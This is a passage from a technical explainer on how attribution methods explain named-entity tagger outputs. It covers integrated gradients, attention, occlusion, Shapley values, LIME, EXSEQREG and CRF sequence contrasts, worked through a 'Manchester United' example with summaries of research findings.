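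*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline at which the model's score is close to zero. The two-word example shows why. As the previous section explained, adding 3 to the ORG emission score at both words and subtracting 3 from every transition into ORG gives a second tagger with the same probabilities. In this second tagger, a baseline of all-zero emission scores has log-odds of −4.693, because the transitions now count heavily against ORG. Integrated gradients then gives "Manchester" +2 and "United" +3.018. "Manchester" therefore counts against ORG in the first tagger and for it in the second, although the two always output the same tags. If the baseline's ORG scores are 3 instead, the second tagger's log-odds return to zero and "Manchester" returns to −1.

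A near-zero score isn't enough to settle the choice of baseline, since very different inputs can have one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns of images altered slightly to push the score to zero. Other baselines can also be legitimate for other questions. Suppose the average word in a collection of travel reports has a LOC score 1 higher than its ORG score. Measured against that average, "Manchester" gets 0, because it leans towards LOC no more than the average word, and "United" gets 2.060.

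A baseline sentence of padding or mask tokens contains no names, so a tagger will probably tag every position O. Its log-odds of ORG over LOC can still be far from zero, perhaps just because one type was more common in training. Users should therefore compute the log-odds on the baseline first and, if they are far from zero, read the scores as an explanation of the difference in log-odds between the input and the baseline. They can also keep "Manchester" in the baseline and replace only the other words, which shows what the context adds to the name.

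Another problem with the path is that no word lies halfway between a padding vector and the vector for "United", so the gradient there describes the model's behaviour on input it never receives. Bau Lab gives this as the reason for discretized versions of integrated gradients, which account for words being discrete.

### From vectors to words

A model receives each token as an embedding of several hundred values, and gradient methods score every value. Rare words also consist of several tokens. Two rounds of merging are then necessary before anyone can read the result, and there is no standard rule for either. In the example, each word has two values, its emission scores, and three common rules already disagree about the integrated gradients:

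| Rule | "Manchester" | "United" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with signs | −1.000 | +1.325 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.000 | 1.325 |
| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | 2.236 | 1.325 |

The emission scores at "Manchester" contribute +1 for ORG and −2 for LOC. Only the signed sum shows that the word counts against ORG on balance, and only this rule preserves completeness. The other two rules rank "Manchester" first. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* sums the signed values. Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm in their translation experiments, and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) also used it. A norm can help find words with a large effect of any kind, but it cannot show whether a word supported a tag.

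Combining the scores of a word's pieces can reverse the order again. If the tokeniser split "Manchester" into two pieces whose norms added up to 2.236, summing them would keep the word ahead of "United", but averaging them would give 1.118 and put it behind. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, a medical study, sums absolute values within each token and averages over the pieces of a word. For Turkish job titles of several tokens, Sarti and colleagues used only the first piece's score. Averaging penalises long, rare words if only one piece matters, while summing can favour them just for having more pieces. Many names are long, rare words, so this choice matters more in NER than in most tasks.

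Some researchers also filter the list before showing it. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* removes tokens of one or two characters, after noting that its tokeniser splits "extubated" into "ex", "tub" and "ated". In a tagger, the same filter would hide the word "in" before "London", even though "in" may be the best evidence that "London" is a location.

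In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found that merging attribution scores to whole words did not make them agree more between training runs. They trained the same model nine times with different random seeds and measured how far the top 20% of scores overlapped between runs. The runs had almost identical accuracy, but the overlap stayed at or below 0.6 even on a task that depends on particular words. Speech recordings have far more input values than sentences, so the disagreement may be smaller for text.

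### What researchers have found in taggers

In principle, a tagged word should often receive most of the attribution for its own tag. A transformer's layers add to each token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector that determines the tag of "London" still contains much of the original embedding of "London". *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) also supports this. It trained taggers with recurrent encoders and a CRF on either the words alone or the context alone, and found that such taggers depend mainly on recognising certain words as names of a given type, with some help from context. A heatmap that attributes the tag of "London" mostly to "London" itself is therefore probably accurate, but the user learns very little from it. It helps to report the tagged word's score separately and rank the other words among themselves.

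Few researchers have applied gradient methods to taggers. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2022 that comparatively little work had tried to interpret taggers by any method, and gradient studies of part-of-speech taggers are especially hard to find. For NER, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used integrated gradients in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement* to choose which words to replace to make a BERT tagger fail. They counted an attack as successful if the tagger got at least one name in the sentence wrong.

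Jin and colleagues conclude from their attribution results that NER models are highly biased towards context words, contrary to the expectation that name words dominate. In the CoNLL-2003 news data, 83.2% of words lie outside names, but these words made up 98.9% of those that integrated gradients ranked as most important. In OntoNotes, a larger collection, the figures were 91.1% and 96.1%.

The attribution target, which the paper describes only as the model's prediction output, may explain at least part of this. If that output covered the whole sentence, words outside names would score highly for contributing to their own O tags, as they do with the joint probability. We could then learn little from the 98.9% about why the model gave the names their types.

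The attacks are only weak evidence that the rankings were right. Choosing words at random lowered the success rate by just 5% on CoNLL-2003 and 10% on OntoNotes. Jin and colleagues improved their results by training an extra network to separate the representations of name words from those of context words. This lowered the share of context words among the top-ranked words on CoNLL-2003 to 81.3% and raised the success rate with one replaced word from 25% to 36%. But the scores then referred to altered representations, and a ranking that finds good attack targets doesn't necessarily reflect how the original tagger works.

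### The dispute over attention

Attention weights offer an explanation that the model has already computed. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to all the tokens it can read, and these weights add up to 1. The head then builds a new vector as a weighted sum:

Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are query, key and value vectors computed from the tokens, and d is the dimension of a key vector. The softmax produces the weights. If the weight from "United" to "Manchester" were 0.8, it would not necessarily measure how important "Manchester" is for the tag of "United".

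But a word's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose that the attention weights from "United" are 0.8 for "beat" and 0.2 for "Manchester", and that, before weighting, their value vectors would add 0.1 and 3 to the gap between the ORG and LOC scores. The contributions are then 0.08 and 0.6, so "Manchester" contributes more than seven times as much as "beat" with a quarter of the attention. The weights are also never negative, and they are the same whether the user asks about ORG or LOC. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and each layer mixes vectors that are already mixed. Attention rollout, which Bakish and colleagues describe, combines the attention matrices across layers to trace weights back to the input, but it still leaves out the values and the tag.

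In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as explanation with experiments on a range of language tasks. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they found very different sets of attention weights that produced equivalent predictions, so they argued that no single set could explain a prediction. They also found that the weights often did not match gradient-based measures of importance.

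Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that attention can provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one. The two taggers with identical outputs support this, since each uses its own emission scores. The existence of an alternative doesn't show that the actual weights played no part, but it does mean that a user cannot infer their importance from their size. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) adds a condition from the same debate, that an attention layer is unlikely to explain anything if it could be replaced without loss.

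Researchers can check whether attention weights show what a model uses in a particular case by changing the model or its input and observing the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews early experiments that removed whole attention heads. Heads that put high weights on adjacent tokens were among the least important, while some with lower average weights were essential for rare words. *Explainable Statute Prediction* takes a more favourable view of attention and tests it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predicted statutes change.

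Even within one architecture, attention may match a source's influence in some conditions and not in others. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined models that detect fake speech, and compared the attention on each source of information with the effect of intervening on that source. Under one type of attack, the two were correlated (ρ = 0.62, p = 0.03). Under the other, there was no significant correlation (ρ = −0.28, p = 0.35), and removing a branch that consistently received attention reduced the error rate. The attention map was numerically stable in both cases, so a user could not have spotted the problem from the map alone. The paper explains the difference by describing attention as routing, which determines how information is mixed but not how much each source contributes to the decision.

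Attention can also fail to convince people. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that several studies found raw attention weights implausible as explanations, and proposes three ways to train models whose attention looks more like human reasoning. Such training could make the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) compared seven methods, two of them based on attention, and found that integrated gradients did best overall. It did not measure faithfulness.

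According to *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, researchers had refined the original objection by 2026 but had not overturned it. A word with a high attention weight is worth testing, but the test has to be an intervention. In a tagger with a CRF, a word with a low weight can still matter, because the CRF's transitions act after the encoder's attention.

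## What does removing words or features show about a tag?

Removal methods take words or features out of the input, run the tagger again and record how the attribution target changes. Unlike gradient and attention methods, they don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on taggers that aren't neural networks and on commercial systems that return probabilities but whose parameters are private.

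The target is the marginal probability of ORG at "Manchester" in the two-word example, which is 0.581. We remove a word by setting both its emission scores to zero, so that the word itself no longer favours either tag. The transition scores stay the same.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. The part's score is the target's original value minus its value after the removal.

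| Words present | Log-odds of ORG over LOC | Probability of ORG at "Manchester" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.325 | 0.581 |
| Only "Manchester" | −1 | 0.269 |
| Only "United" | 1.325 | 0.790 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing "United" lowers the probability from 0.581 to 0.269, so the word gets +0.312. Removing "Manchester" raises it to 0.790, so that word gets −0.209.

These two scores add up to about 0.10, but removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.081, because a word's effect on the probability depends on the other words. "United" adds 0.312 when "Manchester" is present and 0.290 when it isn't. The log-odds don't have this problem here, because "United" always adds 1.325 and "Manchester" always subtracts 1. If we explain the log-odds, occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients, and they add up exactly. This would rarely hold in a real tagger, where the words also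 interact inside the encoder.

Occlusion can miss a word's influence if another word carries the same information. Suppose that, in a different tagger, either "United" or "beat" is enough to give ORG a probability of 0.9, and that the probability falls to 0.3 if both are removed. Removing either word alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each word gets a score of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.6.

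With a real tagger, the user changes the text rather than the emission scores, and deleting a word causes problems. Deleting "Manchester" removes the token whose tag the user wants to explain. Deleting "beat" puts "United" next to "Arsenal", and the tagger may then read "Manchester United Arsenal" as one name. Replacing the word with a placeholder, such as a mask token, is safer.

### Shapley values

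Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the value of the target when only the words in the set S are present. With n words, the value for word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words. In effect, we start from an empty sentence, add the words one by one and record how much each word changes the target. We then average each word's changes over all possible orders.

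| Order of adding | "Manchester" | "United" |
|---|---|---|
| "Manchester", then "United" | −0.231 | +0.312 |
| "United", then "Manchester" | −0.209 | +0.290 |
| Average | −0.220 | +0.301 |

The averages add up to 0.081, the total change. Shapley values always add up to the total change, because the steps in each order lead from the empty sentence to the full one. They also split the credit equally between the two redundant clues. "United" and "beat" each get 0.3, because each raises the probability by 0.6 when it comes first and by nothing when it comes second.

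The drawback is the number of runs. For a sentence of six words, occlusion runs the tagger seven times, and exact Shapley values take 2⁶ = 64 runs. A sentence of thirty words would take more than a billion runs for exact Shapley values, so programs usually sample some of the orders. Taggers have the advantage that each run returns the marginals at every token, so the same 64 runs can explain all six tags.

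### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the tagger's behaviour around one input. Güngör and colleagues describe how it works. The program creates many versions of the text with randomly chosen words missing and runs the model on each. It records each version as a list z, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is missing, and fits a linear formula to the resulting probabilities:

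g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

The coefficient φᵢ is the score of word i. The fit minimises the weighted squared errors plus a penalty for using too many words. Versions closer to the original text get more weight.

The example has only four versions, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the two versions missing one word have 0.5 each, and the empty version has 0.1. Without the penalty, "United" gets +0.307 and "Manchester" gets −0.214. These scores lie between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values. Equal weights would give the Shapley values here, and the scores would approach the occlusion scores as the empty version's weight approached zero. For longer sentences, equal weights no longer give Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method (2017) uses weights that do.

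A few thousand random versions of a thirty-word sentence cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so two runs of LIME can give different scores for the same tag. Another problem for taggers is that LIME usually treats a text as a bag of words and removes every occurrence of a word at once, as Güngör and colleagues point out. In "Manchester United beat Manchester City", it could not separate the effect of the first "Manchester" from that of the second. One extension of LIME removes random stretches of the sentence instead, so that each feature has a position.

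### Texts with missing words

All three methods run the model on texts like "Manchester [mask] beat Arsenal in London". If the training data contained nothing similar, the model may react to the strange input as well as to the missing information. A drop in the probability of ORG could then mean that "United" mattered, or only that the tagger handles mask tokens badly. The problem is worse for Shapley values and LIME than for occlusion, because many of the texts they test are missing most of their words.

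With infilling, a language model replaces the missing word with plausible alternatives, and the user averages the tagger's output over them. This keeps the texts natural, but the score measures what the word adds to what the rest of the sentence already implies, not whether the tagger relied on the word. If "United" is removed after "Manchester", for example, a language model would probably suggest "United" and "City". Both make the name a football club, so the probability of ORG would barely move and "United" would get a score near zero, even if the tagger relied on it.

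Another approach is to train a new model on data with the same parts missing, so that gaps are normal. Güngör and colleagues describe a form of Shapley value that requires a new model for each subset of features. But the new model can learn to use other clues. If a tagger trained without "United" finds the clubs by using "beat" and "Arsenal", its accuracy hardly falls, even if the original tagger depended on "United". Retraining therefore measures how easily other features in the data can replace the missing one. A compromise that takes less computation is to mask random words while training the original tagger. The explanations then rely on kinds of input the tagger has seen before, but they only describe taggers trained in this way.

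### Removing features inside a name

EXSEQREG, the method by Güngör and colleagues that explains a whole name instead of each token, adapts LIME to sequence models. They tested it on a tagger for Turkish and Finnish, where word endings carry much of the grammar. The tagger uses a recurrent encoder and a CRF, and its input includes morphological tags such as "plural" or "genitive case". EXSEQREG scores these tags in five steps:

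1. It takes a region, which in NER is the run of tokens that make up one name.
2. It removes one morphological tag at a time from every token in the region and runs the tagger again.
3. It converts the scores of tag sequences into probabilities of entity types. Their tagging scheme also marks the last word of a name and names of a single word, so three entity types make 13 tags. A four-word stadium name then has 13⁴ = 28,561 possible sequences. EXSEQREG keeps only those that treat the whole region as one name of one type, or as no name at all.
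4. It describes each altered input with a row of numbers, one for each feature: 1 if the feature is present, −1 if EXSEQREG removed it and 0 if it was never there. LIME uses 0 for both kinds of absence.
5. It fits a linear model to the changes in probability by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. With C for the rows, Δp for the changes and e for the scores, it minimises ‖Δp − Ce‖² + ‖e‖².

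Güngör and colleagues illustrate the regression with a sentence that has two features, "Non-emotional" and "Emotional". Removing the former raises the probability of the label "Positive" by 0.3, and removing the latter lowers it by 0.1. The unaltered sentence supplies the last row:

| "Non-emotional" | "Emotional" | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

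The solution is −0.08 for "Non-emotional" and +0.08 for "Emotional". The signs are right, but the scores are the same size even though removing "Non-emotional" had three times the effect of removing "Emotional". When there are only two features, the published formula always gives them exactly opposite scores. If removing either one lowered the probability by 0.3, both would get zero.

The general solution shows why. If oₘ is the occlusion score of feature m and the region has n features, then

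eₘ = 0.4 oₘ − c Σ o, where c = (2n − 1) / (5(n² − 3n + 5))

Each score is therefore two fifths of the occlusion score, minus an amount that is the same for every feature in the region. The features rank in the same order as with occlusion, but a score can have the wrong sign. Suppose only one of three features matters, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.5. It gets +0.1, and the two irrelevant features get −0.1 each. With ten features the distortion is smaller, and the relevant feature gets +0.175 while the others get −0.025 each. The changes in probability are a better guide to whether a feature helped or hurt.

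EXSEQREG has two other limits. Its type probabilities leave out the CRF's transition scores, which did little harm in the two-word example but can matter elsewhere. If staying within LOC added 3 instead of 1, the CRF would tag both words LOC, by 5 to 4, but EXSEQREG's formula would still give ORG a probability of 0.731. EXSEQREG also removes features only inside the region, so "beat" and "Arsenal" get no score for the tags of "Manchester United". Güngör and colleagues acknowledge that names often depend on neighbouring words, and propose altering the neighbouring words in future work.

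They applied the method to 22,364 regions in Turkish and 25,578 in Finnish and ranked the morphological tags by their average scores. Many of the results make linguistic sense. In Turkish, the tag for proper nouns came first for people, places and organisations. A possessive ending that is common in names of organisations and places, but never used in people's names, ranked 4th for organisations, 2nd for places and 169th for people. In Finnish, the case that means roughly "in" ranked first for places, and four other cases were among the next six tags.

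One result looks like an effect of the removal itself. The rare Turkish tag "Almost" ranked 6th for organisations and 4th for locations, although it almost never belongs to the correct reading of a word. The tagger receives all possible readings of each word and chooses between them. Güngör and colleagues suggest that removing "Almost" made a wrong reading look more probable, which then lowered the probability of the correct entity type. The tag could therefore seem important even if it contributed nothing to the original prediction.

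They also compared the Finnish rankings with the hand-written rules of another tagger. For locations, all seven morphological tags that EXSEQREG ranked as important also appeared in the rules. For expressions of time, only one in eight did. This comparison tests only whether the rankings are plausible, because a neural tagger might not use the clues that linguists would choose.

In a further experiment, they took the two highest-ranked tags for Finnish locations and eight tags from the middle of the ranking, removed each one from the dataset and trained a new tagger, with two runs for each tag. They expected the top two to matter most, but removing a middle-ranked tag lowered F1 on average by 1.31 points more than removing one of the top tags and 1.07 points more than removing the other. (F1 combines precision, the share of a tagger's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of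 the correct answers that it finds.) They suggest that common tags occur together with others that can replace them. This is the weakness of retraining described above, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes the rankings.

### Names against context

EXSEQREG does not change the surrounding words, so it cannot show whether a tagger recognised "Manchester United" from the name or from the rest of the sentence. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, by Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, examined this for whole datasets with its word-only and context-only taggers. The word-only version of the recurrent tagger was a logistic regression on each word's vector. The context-only version used the encoder's states for the words before and after, but not the word itself.

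They also fine-tuned a version of BERT on single words. For the context-only condition, they used the full tagger and replaced each word in turn with an unused token at test time, instead of training a new BERT. The table gives F1 per token. The taggers in the first two columns of results were trained on CoNLL-2003, and those in the last column on MUC-6, an older news dataset.

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
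|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent tagger with CRF, full | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Word only (logistic regression) | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Context only, both sides | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, full | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, word hidden at test time | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Words alone gave better results than context alone in every case, but by only 3 points for BERT on MUC-6. Part of the advantage comes from repetition, since 64.6% of the name tokens in the CoNLL-2003 test set also appear in the training set, compared with 41.55% for the Wikipedia text. The useful contexts are also specific to each dataset. Nearly a third of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set occur in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and 35% of the people in the MUC-6 test set follow a title such as "Mr".

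BERT's results with hidden words may partly reflect the placeholder, which was absent during fine-tuning. BERT may have treated it like a rare word, which is often a name. On CoNLL-2003, its precision was only 43.1% and its recall was 64.1%, so it often marked ordinary words as names. The recurrent tagger, which had learned to work without the word, had higher precision (70.1%) than recall (52.1%). But BERT's precision on MUC-6 was 75.6%, so the placeholder doesn't always have this effect.

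To see how a tagger weighs the two sources when it has both, Agarwal and colleagues built a recurrent tagger that keeps the word vector and the context vector separate and multiplies each by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, before adding them. The average gates on CoNLL-2003 were:

| Tokens | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Names, correct tag | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Names, wrong tag | 0.906 | 0.651 |
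| Other words, correct tag | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Other words, wrong tag | 0.900 | 0.613 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tagger relies too much on the word, since only the word gate changes when the tagger gets a name wrong. This evidence is rather weak because a gate, like an attention weight, does not by itself measure a contribution. The word gate could also drop because the tagger gives unfamiliar words less weight, which would be sensible.

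They also asked people to guess the type of a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. For 200 words that the context-only recurrent tagger got wrong, a majority of three annotators chose the correct type in 23.5% of cases and the same wrong type in 55.5%, and there was no majority in the remaining 21%. The context was often misleading. For example, one sentence called Alessandra Mussolini the granddaughter of [blank]'s "Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini". The annotators chose a person, but the hidden word was "Italy". So it may be reasonable for a tagger to give the word priority over its context.

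But BERT was right in 49.3% of the cases where the annotators failed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it had seen similar contexts in training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found a related effect in tests where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They removed all the nouns from 368 newly written items and ran eight large language models on them. All eight kept more of their performance on items in the style of a familiar benchmark than on items without its typical cues. When the researchers instead removed the function words that carried those cues, the advantage reversed. High accuracy with missing words may therefore reflect how people wrote the test more than what the model understands.

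People who saw only the word, without its sentence, had a different difficulty. In CoNLL-2003, a city name such as "Philadelphia" often refers to a sports team and counts as an organisation, but these annotators marked it as a location. "Manchester" on its own is ambiguous for the same reason.

### Why these results don't explain a single tag

The word-only and context-only taggers show what a model can learn from each source, not what the full tagger used for a particular name. On CoNLL-2003, the word-only logistic regression correctly tagged 74.3% of the name tokens and the context-only recurrent tagger 52.1%, so both must have been right on at least 26% of the tokens. For example, in "in London", both the word and the context suggest a location, and the full tagger could have used either or both. To find out, a user has to alter the full tagger's input.

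Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, measured this overlap name by name. They trained one BERT classifier on names alone and another on sentences with the name masked, and then calculated how much each source x helped to predict the correct type y:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ p(y | no input) + log₂ p(y | x)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is measured in bits. One bit means the source doubled the probability of the correct type, and a negative value means it lowered that probability. In an example sentence about a "Mr. Apple", the context had a PVI of 1.63 bits, so it roughly tripled the probability of a person. The name had a PVI of −6.62 bits, so it divided that probability by almost 100.

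Conflicts like this are rare. In CoNLL-2003, the information carried by the name and by its context differed by less than half a bit for 18,266 of 23,499 names, or 78%. Across the six datasets that Ma and colleagues examined, names carried more information than context on average. They also added 1,000 examples to a training set of 1,000 random ones. F1 on unfamiliar names fell by 0.23 points when the name and context in the added examples were about equally informative, but rose by 3.68 points when the context was more informative. They conclude that a tagger still tends to learn the name when the context is equally informative.

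The best way to find out whether a tagger follows a name or its context is to test it on sentences where the two conflict. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) describes a test set of names that a popular tagger gets wrong even though the context makes their type clear. It uses the term "name regularity bias" for relying on the name and ignoring the context. The paper tested taggers that receive a few annotated examples along with each input. The examples consistently helped on a control set with the same names in easier contexts, but they helped less or did harm where the name was misleading.

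### Newer taggers

Large language models can do NER from a written instruction, and they have learned many names before any NER training. *DynamicNER* (2024) compared two prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, without task-specific training. On CoNLL-2003, the model chose the right type for 90.1% of names when given only the name, and for 94.2% when also given the sentence. The gain was between 3 and 5 points on all six datasets. A name on its own is a fairly normal prompt for a language model, so the objection about unnatural inputs has less force here. But the model only had to classify names that had already been found, which is easier than tagging, and the paper did not test the context alone.

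*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) asked whether generative models have memorised which label belongs to which name. It tested eight models with five examples in the prompt and no further training, and also replaced the usual label names with symbols. The models did much worse without further training, which the paper takes as evidence that they had not memorised the labels. This doesn't show that they use context, because a model may have learned from ordinary news articles that Manchester United is a football club without ever having seen the tag ORG beside the name.

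The advantage of names over context also depends on the text. *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PVI measurement on the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic. With five broad types, the average PVI was −0.18 bits for names and +0.41 for context. With eighteen narrower types, the figures were −0.31 and +1.19. A classifier given only the name did worse than one that guessed from the frequencies of the types. One likely reason is that Sarkar and colleagues chose test verses with rare names, so about half of the test names never appeared in the training data.

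The taggers they trained still depended heavily on familiar names. With the broad types, a tagger based on the encoder MuRIL found and correctly labelled 80.6% of the names it had seen in training and 24.0% of those it had not. Gemini 3 Flash, which received only five examples with each request, scored 86.3% and 67.2% on the same two groups, although its training data may have included the epic.

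Most of the trained taggers' errors were names they missed entirely. The context classifiers had an easier task, because the mask showed them where the name was. A fairer comparison uses names that have several meanings and appear in a less common one, as when "Apple" is a person. Sarkar and colleagues found 1,227 of these. MuRIL gave the right type for 24.2% and a wrong one for 32.6%, and missed the rest. Gemini was right for 59.5% and wrong for 27.1%. So even in a text where context carries most of the information about a name's type, a trained tagger can still rely on the name itself.

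## How can an explanation cover an entity boundary, a missed entity or a whole tag sequence?

Some tagging errors involve several tags. A tagger can end a name early, with B-ORG on "Manchester" and O on "United", or miss the name, with O on both words. In a fixture list that reads "Manchester United Arsenal", it can merge two clubs into one by putting I-ORG on "Arsenal" instead of B-ORG. A single tag doesn't show which of these errors the tagger made. When "United" is tagged O, the tagger ended the name early if "Manchester" is tagged B-ORG, but missed the name if "Manchester" is tagged O.

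A user can turn each of these errors into a question about two complete tag sequences: why did the tagger output y rather than y′? In a CRF, the log-odds between them are easy to compute, because both probabilities have the same normalising sum Z(x), which cancels:

ln [p(y | x) / p(y′ | x)] = s(x, y) − s(x, y′)

The answer is the difference between the scores of the two tag sequences, which can be computed without the forward-backward algorithm. Emission scores cancel at every token where the two sequences have the same tag.

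In the two-word example, ORG-ORG scores 4 and LOC-LOC scores 3, so the log-odds are 4 − 3 = 1. "Manchester" contributes 1 − 2 = −1 and "United" contributes 2 − 0 = +2. The transitions contribute nothing because both sequences repeat a tag.

When the target was the tag of "Manchester" alone, the scores were −1.0 and +1.325. "United" gets a higher score here because the target now includes its own tag. For the single tag, "United" had an effect only through the transitions, which limit that effect to 2. The contrast has no such limit, so an ORG score of 10 at "United" would contribute 10. The totals also differ, at 1 for the contrast and 0.325 for the single tag. Two sequences put LOC on "Manchester", each with a score of 3, and the marginal counts both, which lowers the log-odds by ln 2 = 0.693. It also counts ORG-LOC in favour of ORG, which adds 0.018, so the single-tag total is 1 − 0.693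 + 0.018 = 0.325.

The choice of rival matters too. LOC-ORG also scores 3, but it gives a different explanation:

| Contrast | "Manchester" | "United" | Transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORG-ORG against LOC-LOC | −1 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| ORG-ORG against LOC-ORG | −1 | 0 | +2 | 1 |

The first row is for someone who suspects that the tagger might have labelled the whole name as a place. The second row mostly shows that the CRF gives mixed names low scores. A user with no specific alternative in mind can compare the output with all other sequences together, which gives ln(0.570 / 0.430) = 0.282, but this target again requires Z(x).

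The contrast is linear in the emission scores, so input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion all attribute the same amount of it to each score. The encoder that produces these scores is not linear, so the methods can give different results when they trace the scores back to words.

### Boundaries and missed names

To show a boundary error, we need the tag O and new scores. Suppose "Manchester" has emission scores of 3 for B-ORG and 1 for O, and "United" has 1 for I-ORG and 2 for O. The transition from B-ORG to I-ORG adds 0.5, the transition from O to O adds 1, and the other transitions used here add nothing. The next word, "beat", is always tagged O, and we ignore all other readings.

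| Reading | Tags | Emission scores | Transition scores | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | B-ORG, I-ORG | 3 + 1 | 0.5 + 0 | 4.5 | 14.0% |
| Name ends early | B-ORG, O | 3 + 2 | 0 + 1 | 6 | 62.9% |
| Name missed | O, O | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 5 | 23.1% |

The tagger ends the name early. The marginal probability of O at "United" is 86%, but this includes both the reading with the short name and the reading with no name, so explaining it would not answer a question about the boundary. The short name scores 6 and the whole name 4.5. "United" contributes 1 to the difference of 1.5, and the transitions contribute 0.5. "Manchester" contributes nothing through its own emission scores, because its tag is the same in both readings, but it may still have lowered the I-ORG score at "United" through the encoder.

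These two sequences differ in only one tag, so the contrast equals the log-odds of that tag given the other tags. This also holds for the merged clubs, where only the tag of "Arsenal" changes, but not for a missed name of several words, where every tag in the name has to change.

If the B-ORG score at "Manchester" falls from 3 to 1.5, the short name drops to 4.5 and the whole name to 3, and the tagger misses the name. The contrast between the missed name and the whole one is then 5 − 3 = 2. "Manchester" contributes −0.5, since its score still slightly favours a name, "United" contributes +1, and the transitions contribute +1.5. Most of the preference therefore comes from a general tendency to continue with O, which highlighting words cannot show. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would leave this tendency out, because the contrast is already 1.5 at that baseline and the two word scores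 add up to only 0.5. An explanation of a missed name should list the transitions as a separate item.

In a longer sentence, the user must also decide whether to keep the other tags fixed. Fixing them confines the change to the name, but the rival sequence may then be one that the tagger would never produce. A program can instead force the desired tags onto the name and rerun Viterbi decoding to choose the rest. If other tags change, the contrast also includes their scores, and the user needs to see those changes to interpret it correctly.

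*Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies LIME and SHAP to taggers for Chinese texts about eczema and measures how much of a name's attribution falls on its first and last tokens. The share was 68.1% with SHAP and 62.8% with LIME. The paper's own method combines the two, weighting them partly by these boundary scores. In the combined explanation, the median score of boundary tokens was 1.003 times that of other tokens, compared with 0.995 for SHAP and 0.652 for LIME.

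These measures do not show why a name ends where it does. The method deliberately gives boundary tokens higher weights, so a high score partly reflects that weighting. Both words of "Manchester United" are boundary tokens, so the share would be 100% whatever the tagger had done. The measures also leave out the word after the name, although "beat" may be the best evidence that the name has ended.

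Li and colleagues also added penalties to the training of five taggers, four of them with a CRF, to make explanations more stable and more focused on boundaries. F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.41 points. The published training algorithm takes its explanations from attention, so these small gains are only weak evidence about the combined LIME and SHAP scores.

*AutoTriggER* (2021) scores whole phrases in the sentence as evidence for an entity, excluding any that contain the entity's name. It measures the effect of hiding each phrase while varying the words around it. In the example, "beat Arsenal" could be a candidate phrase for "Manchester United". These phrases don't explain an existing tagger's output, because their scores come from a separately trained classifier of entity tokens and the phrases are then used to train a new NER model.

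### Why explanations of neighbouring tags don't add up

It is tempting to explain each tag in a name separately and add the scores. In the two-word example with ORG and LOC, integrated gradients gives these results:

| Attribution target | "Manchester" | "United" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORG over LOC at "Manchester" | −1.000 | +1.325 | 0.325 |
| ORG over LOC at "United" | −0.735 | +2.000 | 1.265 |
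| Sum of the two | −1.735 | +3.325 | 1.590 |
| ORG-ORG over LOC-LOC | −1.000 | +2.000 | 1.000 |

The sum counts each word twice, once for its own tag and once for its effect on the neighbour's tag. Probabilities have the same problem, since the marginals of ORG at the two words are 0.581 and 0.780, which multiply to 0.453, but the joint probability of ORG-ORG is 0.570.

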